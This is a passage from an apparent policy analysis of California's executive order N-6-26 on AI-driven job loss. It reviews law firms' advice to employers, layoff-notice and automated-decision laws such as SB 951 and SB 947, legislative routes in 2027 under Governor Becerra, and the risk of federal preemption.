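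Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, said they could use the order to argue that the Legislature should wait before passing SB 951, because LWDA had until mid-November to recommend changes to Cal-WARN. It is unclear whether any business group made this argument. If one did, it did not persuade legislators, who passed the bill in August after removing many of its requirements. There is no evidence that they removed them because of LWDA's review.

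### Around the November deadline

One news search for the weeks around November 17 found no comments from employers, unions or law firms on LWDA's recommendations, which they had not seen. Item 4 required LWDA to consult unions and employer groups about collective bargaining, so some of them may know what it was considering on that subject. Item 2 has no such requirement, so LWDA could have written its advice on Cal-WARN without consulting either group.

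The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) collects praise for the GovOps proposals on dangerous AI models, which Newsom had released the day before. Those proposals came from the September order, not N-6-26. Those quoted include Governor-elect Xavier Becerra and AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of advanced AI.

### What law firms told employers

At least a dozen law firms published alerts about N-6-26. They generally agreed that the order created no immediate duties for private employers. Elena Baca, who co-chairs the employment law department at Paul Hastings, described the order to the Daily Journal as a mandate for agencies "to undertake analyses and report back."

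The firms disagreed more about how quickly employers should act. Akin Gump summarized the order and said when to expect the agencies' work. K&L Gates wrote in *California Lays the Groundwork for More Sweeping AI Workforce Regulation* (2026) that the time for employers to get ahead of new obligations was "narrowing." Barnes & Thornburg warned that employers who dismissed the order as a distant policy debate would "likely be caught flat-footed."

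Law firms publish these alerts partly to attract clients, and they sell many of the audits and reviews they recommend, so they gain when employers feel they must act quickly. The advice may still be right, and some of the most urgent advice concerned laws already in force. But an employer should ask which law requires each step before paying for it.

The alerts also went out of date quickly. Duane Morris' *California State Agencies Ordered to Study the Impact of AI in Employment* (2026), for example, describes an early version of SB 951, including requirements that legislators later dropped. Employers with a checklist from the spring should replace it.

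### Checking the advice against the order

The most important misreading concerns item 6, which assigns twice-yearly summaries to EDD. Nothing in the order requires employers to report data, but Ogletree Deakins wrote that EDD's reports "may require employers to report data." Reed Smith used the misleading phrase "biannual employer reporting" but then described EDD's task correctly. Jared Slater's *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order Regarding Growing AI Trend in Employment* correctly assigned the summaries to EDD.

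Reed Smith argued that data on AI and hiring could lead to new duties for employers, as pay data had. In 2020 California began requiring employers with 100 or more employees to report pay and demographic data each year. Two years later, legislators expanded the reports and made employers publish pay ranges in job advertisements. However, the pay law was mandatory from the start, while item 6 is not, and legislators had just removed a mandatory hiring notice from SB 951.

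Several firms also made the order sound tougher on severance than it is. Barnes & Thornburg wrote that agencies must consider "required severance," and Littler's *California Executive Order Focuses on Worker Protections for Disruption Caused by AI* (Rosenquist, MacDonald and colleagues) used the same phrase. Item 3a calls for a review of "policies and practices" that include severance, which LWDA could complete without recommending a mandate. The confusion may come from the Governor's announcement, which listed "severance standards" among the policies to explore.

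Dechert combined the severance review with the review of Cal-WARN and wrote that LWDA would draw on countries that mandate severance, though the order refers only to "other countries." Dechert also wrote that EDD was responsible for the plan to promote Work Sharing, but item 3b gives that task to LWDA. An employer that wanted to see the plan could therefore ask the wrong agency.

Dechert and Barnes & Thornburg both expected the state's data to help workers sue for discrimination, but the unemployment tracker is unlikely to help much. If a woman laid off by the Fresno company accused it of discriminating against women, the tracker might show, at most, that unemployment claims rose among women in similar jobs. The company's own records would be much better evidence, because the tracker does not name employers or show how the company chose whom to lay off. The research review on AI's effects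 on different demographic groups could provide useful background if the state publishes it.

### Advice based on existing law

The advice to check automated decision tools has the strongest legal basis. Since October 2025, state civil rights regulations have applied existing discrimination law to software that helps employers decide whom to hire, promote or lay off. Employers must keep the data from these tools for four years. The regulations also make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant evidence if someone sues. They do not require testing, though K&L Gates lists it among the obligations.

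From January 1, 2027, California's privacy regulations will add duties for larger businesses that let software replace, or largely replace, human judgment in decisions such as hiring and firing. These businesses will have to tell people about the software before using it, explain its role on request, and let people opt out or, in many cases, appeal to a human.

The automated-decision rules cover AI that helps choose who loses a job, while SB 951 covers AI that takes over the job. If the Fresno company replaces 45 agents with an AI system but picks them by seniority, the automated-decision rules largely don't apply. If it uses software to rank employees for 60 layoffs caused by a budget cut, those rules apply but SB 951's disclosure requirement does not. Some of the alerts recommend a single "AI audit" for everything, which blurs this distinction.

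Duane Morris recommended checking every layoff for adverse impact, meaning a much greater effect on one group than another. Suppose the Fresno company's 150 employees are half women and half men, and it lays off 40 women and 20 men. It keeps 47% of the women and 73% of the men, so women's retention rate is 64% of men's. A common rule of thumb treats anything below 80% as a warning sign. The company may have a lawful explanation, such as closing a team made up mostly of women, but it would be better to examine the decision before anyone leaves. The law generally does not require this analysis, but it prohibits the discrimination the analysis might reveal.

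Companies also have reason to check their existing severance plans, because they have to honor them. If a company offers severance in a group layoff in return for a promise not to sue, federal law requires it to give workers aged 40 or over a period of 45 days to consider giving up age-discrimination claims and seven days to change their minds. The company must also give them the job titles and ages of the people it did and did not select. If it doesn't take these steps, the worker can keep the money and still sue for age discrimination.

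The order does not change private-sector bargaining, but Rosenquist and colleagues note that federal law already requires unionized employers to bargain over automation's effects on workers, including retraining and pay.

### Advice that SB 951 makes necessary

In May, tracking which tasks AI had taken over was just a precaution. From January 1, 2027, a company will need that information for any layoff notice that SB 951 covers. Human resources may not have it, and the best time to collect it is when managers approve an AI system, because they usually have to explain what work it will do and how much money it will save.

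The advice to record the reasons for a layoff also becomes more important. Littler's lawyers distinguish between layoffs caused by automation, layoffs caused by concerns about productivity and layoffs that free up money to invest in AI. SB 951 clearly covers only the first.

Littler also told employers to word their statements about AI and layoffs carefully. This is good advice if it means keeping the layoff notice, the staff memo and the investor presentation consistent. But the disclosure requirement in SB 951 depends on what caused the layoff, so a company cannot avoid it by calling automation a "restructuring."

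Written records carry a risk because workers who sue can usually obtain them. An email saying that AI will let the company "get rid of" older staff would be very damaging. Requests for legal advice are generally confidential, which is one reason to involve a lawyer in sensitive decisions, but a lawyer cannot make the underlying facts confidential. Still, an employer with good reasons for a layoff is usually better off writing them down at the time than reconstructing them for a court two years later.

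### Advice that is only precaution

Dechert advised employers to plan layoffs around expected changes to Cal-WARN and severance. If the Fresno company had taken this literally and given 90 days' notice, it would have paid for an extra month of notice that the law still does not require. A company can estimate what stricter rules would cost without following them early.

The firms also suggested that employers plan to retrain staff, list all their AI tools and put one person in charge of them. The California Workplace Law Blog, by lawyers at Jackson Lewis, recommended keeping a human involved in decisions. SB 947 will require this for firing and discipline when it takes effect in July 2027. A list of AI tools is inexpensive and would help with several of the laws already discussed. Retraining can be worthwhile if the company has other jobs to fill, but neither the order nor SB 951 requires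 it.

Watching the Cal-WARN review is also just a precaution. Even if Newsom publishes LWDA's recommendations, employers will not have to follow them unless the Legislature passes a law.

### A preparation list for employers

| When | What to do | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Keep data from automated hiring, promotion and layoff tools for four years | State civil rights regulations, in force since October 1, 2025 |
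| Before any group layoff | Count job losses over 30 days under state law and 90 days under federal law, and give 60 days' notice if required | Cal-WARN and the federal WARN Act, already in force |
| Before asking laid-off workers aged 40 or over to give up age claims | Give them the required time and information | Older Workers Benefit Protection Act, already in force |
| Before automating work done by union members | Bargain over the effects on workers | National Labor Relations Act, already in force for most private employers |
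| By January 1, 2027 | Prepare notices and an opt-out or appeal process for software that makes major employment decisions | State privacy regulations, mainly for larger businesses |
| From January 1, 2027 | Add the AI disclosure to Cal-WARN notices when technology is a substantial cause | SB 951 |
| By July 1, 2027 | Have a person review any firing or discipline that relies on AI, using other evidence | SB 947 |
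| When LWDA's recommendations become public | Estimate what they would cost if they became law | None; item 2 set a November 17, 2026 deadline for LWDA, not for employers |

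## Turning recommendations into law in 2027

LWDA's recommendations will bind nobody unless the Legislature, the next governor or a state agency acts on them. Xavier Becerra succeeds Newsom on January 4, 2027, and an ordinary bill he signs that year would take effect on January 1, 2028. The budget for the year starting July 1, 2027 could fund retraining or subsidized jobs sooner.

Becerra has promised to track AI's effects on jobs and to support displaced workers, but his AI platform does not mention layoff notices, severance or unemployment benefits. His pledge to legislate in January concerns dangerous AI models.

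### Routes to a binding rule

The order's stated aim, as Reed Smith quotes it, is to "help guide future policymaking and regulations." Several routes could turn that guidance into something binding:

| Route | Who decides | Subjects it could carry | Earliest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill | A majority of each house, and the governor | Cal-WARN thresholds, longer notice, severance, wage insurance | January 1, 2028 |
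| Urgency bill | Two-thirds of each house, and the governor | The same subjects | As soon as it becomes law |
| Budget | The governor proposes; a majority of each house approves | Retraining, subsidized jobs, Work Sharing outreach, CalCompute | July 1, 2027, for most new money |
| Regulation | An agency, with review by the Office of Administrative Law | Details of existing laws and programs | About July 1, 2027, or sooner in an emergency |
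| Executive order | The governor | Publication of the recommendations, new agency deadlines, the state's own use of AI | Immediately |

Only a bill could lower Cal-WARN's 50-person threshold or require severance. An urgency bill would take effect before 2028, but it needs 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. SB 951 received that many votes in both houses in August, but by then legislators had removed most of what employers disliked. A bill that lowered the threshold or required severance would probably lose some of those votes.

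The budget is the natural route for programs that cost the state money. Along with the budget, legislators pass "trailer bills," which make the changes in law needed to carry it out. These bills can pass with a simple majority and take effect immediately. Legislators could use one in June 2027 to open subsidized jobs to people without children. A severance mandate would fit poorly in the budget process because private employers would pay for it.

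An agency can issue regulations that fill in the details of a law, but it cannot change the law itself. For example, a regulation could explain when AI is a "substantial" cause of a layoff, but it could not require notice of layoffs that Cal-WARN does not cover. EDD receives the notices and the Labor Commissioner investigates violations, so the state would first have to determine which of them has the authority to issue the regulation.

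Examples published on EDD's website might still have to go through formal rulemaking, because California generally requires it for any rule an agency applies broadly, even if the agency calls it guidance. The agency must allow at least 45 days for public comment, and the Office of Administrative Law then has 30 working days for its review. An agency that published a proposal in early January would have barely enough time to get a regulation in force by July 1. The state's civil rights regulations on automated hiring tools took about 16 months to go from formal proposal to taking effect.

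Becerra could issue an executive order on his first day. He could publish LWDA's recommendations or require a formal review whenever unemployment claims from AI-exposed occupations rise for several months. He could also direct state departments to consult workers before introducing AI. But he could not use an ordinary executive order to make a private company give 90 days' notice.

### The 2027 calendar

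The new Legislature convenes at noon on December 7 (California State Assembly, *2026 Legislative Calendar*, 2026), and members can start introducing bills that day (Zavala, *What to expect in next week's new legislative session in Sacramento*, 2026). The previous session ended on November 30, so as of early December no bill for 2027 could cite LWDA's work. Some legislators may have announced plans in November or December, but the searches did not cover their statements.

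The state constitution fixes some of the dates below. According to the California Budget & Policy Center, legislative leaders set most bill deadlines each year, and the last day to pass bills in odd-numbered years is usually in September. The estimated dates are based on the California State Senate's *2025 Tentative Legislative Calendar* (2024) because no 2027 calendar was found.

| Date | Event | Status |
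|---|---|---|
| December 7, 2026 | New session opens | Fixed |
| January 4, 2027 | Becerra takes office | Fixed |
| January 10 | Governor's budget proposal due | Fixed |
| Around February 19 | Last day to introduce most bills | Estimate; February 21 in 2025 |
| Early June | Bills must pass the house where they began | Estimate; June 6 in 2025 |
| June 15 | Legislature must pass the budget bill | Fixed |
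| Around September 10 | Last day to pass bills | Estimate; September 12 in 2025 |
| Mid-October | Last day for Becerra to sign or veto them | Estimate |
| January 1, 2028 | Ordinary 2027 laws take effect | Fixed |

McCormick (2026) argues in *The Clock Starts Monday* that such deadlines can determine a bill's fate long before a vote. The February deadline matters most for LWDA's recommendations. If they aren't made public until March, a legislator could still add them to an existing bill, but committees would have less time to examine them.

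Committees also normally have to wait 30 days after a bill is introduced before hearing it. A bill introduced on December 7 could have its first hearing on January 7, three days after Becerra takes office.

The session lasts two years, so a bill that stalls in 2027 may survive into 2028. The extra time could help a proposal on hiring freezes, because EDD's study of AI and hiring is due on January 1, 2028. Legislators could use the study to revise the bill, though a bill still in its first house would normally have to pass that house by January 31. The resulting law would ordinarily not take effect until 2029.

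A special session could be faster. On September 30, Newsom left open calling one on AI, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The governor chooses the subjects, and ordinary laws from a special session take effect on the 91st day after it ends. If a session ended on December 31, its laws could take effect on April 1, 2027. Nothing found by early December shows that Newsom had called one on AI and jobs. AVERI urged him in November to consider one, but on AI safety.

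### The change of governor

California executive orders normally stay in force after a governor leaves, until a successor cancels or replaces them. State agencies continued to use the greenhouse gas target in Arnold Schwarzenegger's 2005 order, S-3-05, after Jerry Brown succeeded him. The agencies' duties under N-6-26 should therefore continue after Newsom leaves. EDD's twice-yearly summaries of business feedback run through 2027, and if LWDA has not delivered its recommendations by January 4, it would have to deliver them to Becerra.

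Becerra could end these duties by signing an order, but he could not end the AI disclosure, EDD's quarterly summaries or its hiring study that way, because SB 951 requires them. Another executive order would be a quick way to keep the unemployment tracker going, but a statute would protect it better from later governors.

Becerra has to present his first budget six days after taking office. The Department of Finance prepares much of the proposal before a new governor arrives, so a January budget without money for displaced workers would not necessarily mean that Becerra had rejected the idea. His revised budget, due in mid-May, should be a better guide to his priorities.

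*Artificial Intelligence*, from Xavier Becerra's campaign, overlaps with several parts of the order. He promises to use the state's existing labor market data to track AI's effects on wages, employment and job losses by sector. The findings would guide spending on training and, if necessary, "broader policy intervention." That would give the tracker more influence than it has now, but Becerra does not say how large a rise in job losses would justify intervention.

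He also promises short training programs that workers can combine into larger qualifications, along with "real, reachable transition support." He does not say whether that support would include cash, which LWDA's work on severance and wage insurance could help answer.

Becerra goes further than N-6-26 on the state's own workforce. He says civil servants whose jobs automation would affect should have a voice before the state decides to use it, which is close to what SEIU Local 1000 requested in May. He also promises to fund CalCompute fully, but gives no figure.

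Becerra's AI platform is less clear on taxes. It says the state must be ready to adjust taxes and spending if AI transforms the economy as quickly as many predict. In *Tom Steyer Unveils “A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era” Plan*, the Steyer campaign contended that Becerra had no plan to tax AI companies or share the wealth they create. Steyer, a rival candidate, wanted a "token tax" on companies' use of AI to pay for education and job training. His campaign had an interest in making Becerra look timid, but Becerra's platform does not contain a specific tax on AI.

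Becerra had a separate plan for Hollywood, with larger tax credits and AI protections for studios and on-screen talent, according to TheWrap's *Xavier Becerra Unveils Plan to Protect Hollywood Jobs*. That plan would help an industry with strong unions but do little for insurance clerks or call center workers.

Becerra's pledge to act in January was a response to the November AI safety report. In a statement published by the Governor of California, he said he would work quickly with legislators on safety standards, independent verification, incident reporting and the power to shut down dangerous models. These measures would not help someone who loses a job to an AI system that works as intended. The safety bills could also compete with worker bills for committee and staff time.

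### The AI bills of 2026

Newsom signed seven of the nine union-backed AI bills that reached him in 2026, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). Most of the new laws control how employers use AI or preserve a role for people. They give laid-off workers little direct help, which was the subject of LWDA's item 3 review.

SB 947, by Senator Jerry McNerney, prohibits employers from relying only on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. It applies from July 1, 2027, to public and private employers of any size. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that an employer relying "primarily" on such a system must have a person check the result against the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the result, the employer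 cannot use it to fire or discipline the worker.

The employer must also tell the worker about the system's role and the human review when announcing the decision. Workers can request a description of the data about them that the system used. Earlier versions of the bill would have given them a copy of the previous 12 months of data, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

Suppose the Fresno company uses software to rank its 150 employees and lays off the bottom 60 in August 2027 to save money. If SB 947 treats a layoff as a termination decision, someone would have to check the rankings rather than simply approve the list. The company would also owe all 60 workers a notice if it relied primarily on the software.

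The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If each worker counted as one violation, the company would owe $30,000, far less than the $516,000 in back pay it could owe for failing to give notice under Cal-WARN. Reinstatement, which the Labor Commissioner can also seek, may be a greater deterrent. But the company could argue that the software was only one factor in its decisions, and a worker would find that hard to disprove.

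SB 947 changed substantially before it became law. Newsom vetoed a similar bill in 2025, partly because he considered its requirement to notify workers before using AI too burdensome, according to Fisher Phillips (2026). SB 947 requires notice only after AI is used. During 2026, the bill also lost its appeals process, its coverage of contractors and workers' right to sue to make an employer comply, CalMatters reports. The final version authorizes the Labor Commissioner to enforce the law but no longer requires the commissioner to do so.

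A union contract can replace the law's protections if it explicitly waives them and meets other conditions. The law also lets employers use automated systems where reasonably necessary to meet federal requirements for certain aircraft, defense and space work.

Two more laws limit surveillance. AB 1331 bans employers from using workplace surveillance tools in bathrooms. According to the California Federation of Labor Unions, AB 1883 prohibits AI surveillance that identifies or predicts workers' emotions or collects data from their brains.

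Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson that her hoarse voice had caused her trouble with software that scored her empathy. AB 1883 might cover that software, but an employer could argue that it rates how a worker speaks to patients without inferring what the worker feels. That distinction could determine how much AB 1883 protects call center workers.

Other new laws protect particular jobs more directly. AB 2148 requires public school employees and contractors to be people, and AB 1979 keeps licensed health professionals in charge of clinical decisions. AB 1609 requires businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request. If AB 1609 covers the Fresno company, the company would have to keep enough agents to meet that limit, however capable its AI system became. The law could save more call center jobs than any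 change to Cal-WARN, although the company could employ those agents in another state.

Newsom vetoed SB 903, which would have prohibited replacing mental health workers with AI, and AB 2575, which would have protected health workers from retaliation for refusing to follow an AI recommendation. A limited search did not find his veto messages, which would give his reasons. Becerra may take a different view, so legislators could reasonably reintroduce both bills.

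The history of SB 947 and SB 951 suggests that requirements for disclosure and human review are easier to pass than limits on whom a company can hire or fire. If so, an extra reporting duty would have better prospects in 2027 than a right to bid for other jobs. But both laws passed under Newsom, and legislators sometimes narrow bills because they expect a particular governor to veto them otherwise.

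### State costs and business opposition

The state may have little money for new programs. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported in February on a projected state deficit of $18 billion, about 7% of the $248.3 billion in general fund spending that Newsom proposed for 2026–27 (National Association of State Budget Officers, *California*). The projection predates the enacted budget and is a poor guide to the finances Becerra will face, but new programs will still have to compete with schools and health care for money.

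LWDA's possible recommendations vary greatly in cost. Wage insurance for 10,000 people would cost up to $100 million if the state capped payments at $10,000 per person. Subsidizing six-month jobs for the same number of people would cost $130 million at the rate in the earlier example. A lower Cal-WARN threshold would probably cost the state only a few million dollars a year.

Businesses would pay for mandatory severance, so it would also cost the state little apart from any payments to its own employees. A tight budget could therefore make severance more attractive to legislators but increase opposition from employers. Higher unemployment benefits would be difficult for both the state budget and employers because of the unemployment program's debt.

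That debt has already helped defeat one expansion of unemployment benefits. In 2023 Newsom vetoed a bill to extend them to striking workers. The California Chamber of Commerce thanked him for listening to employers' concerns about the fund's insolvency, according to Piedmont Exedra. Employers could make the same argument against higher benefits for people who lose jobs to AI.

John Kabateck of the National Federation of Independent Business also complained that legislators had rushed the strike bill through at the last minute. A trailer bill on severance or layoff notices would invite the same complaint because legislators often pass trailer bills with little committee review. A regular bill would take longer but give small businesses more chances to point out costs that legislators had missed.

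Unions also have political influence. Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO said businesses had spent millions trying to defeat the 2026 bills, yet most of them passed. The unions' threat over Newsom's presidential campaign may have helped persuade him to sign. Unions will need a different way to influence Becerra, who is starting his first term.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Republicans in Congress and President Donald Trump have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states could also lose some federal broadband money if his administration considered their AI laws too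 burdensome.

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Congress can override a state law, and a court can block one that conflicts with federal law or the US Constitution. ABC News reported that, at the end of September 2026, Congress had not passed comprehensive AI rules and Trump was promoting a voluntary agreement for technology companies to "self-police." Nothing found since then shows that Congress has overridden California's AI employment laws, so they appear to remain enforceable. It is unclear whether the task force has challenged any of them.

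A future federal ban on state AI laws might affect some of California's options more than others. The House proposal applied to state laws that restricted or regulated AI and automated decision systems, but it exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable technology. SB 947 would be highly vulnerable to a similar ban because it directly limits how employers use automated systems. A special charge on AI companies' revenue would also be vulnerable.

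A rule requiring notice of any layoff of 25 people would be much safer. The Fresno company would have to give notice whether it replaced its agents with AI, moved their work to Texas or lost a major customer. The federal WARN Act also preserves workers' rights under other laws, and states have had stricter layoff-notice rules for decades.

The AI disclosure in SB 951 falls in between. It does not restrict any AI system, and it also covers other kinds of automation. But an employer could argue that it penalizes the use of AI by adding paperwork and bad publicity. Employers might also claim that it violates the First Amendment by forcing them to make a disputed statement about why people lost their jobs. Courts give states more freedom to require factual disclosures from businesses, so the First Amendment claim might fail, but a layoff notice that did not mention the cause would avoid it.

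The case for general rules is weaker for severance. A severance law that never mentions AI could still conflict with federal law on employee benefits, even though the Supreme Court upheld Maine's one-time payment requirement in *Fort Halifax*. An employer would have a much better chance of overturning a California law that required monthly payments and made companies decide each month whether a former employee still qualified.

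The protection also depends on what Congress writes. A ban on any state law "relating to" AI could lead to years of litigation over how closely a law had to be connected to AI to be banned. Opponents might then cite legislators' speeches about AI layoffs as evidence even against a law that applied to every layoff. The federal government can also attach conditions to grants, which could put pressure on California even if no court overturned a state law.

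General layoff-notice rules are therefore the safest choice legally, but they affect more employers and are likely to meet more opposition in Sacramento. They also do not identify which jobs AI is replacing. California could reduce the legal risk by putting a lower notice threshold and the AI disclosure in separate sections of the law, with a clause keeping each in force if a court struck down the other.
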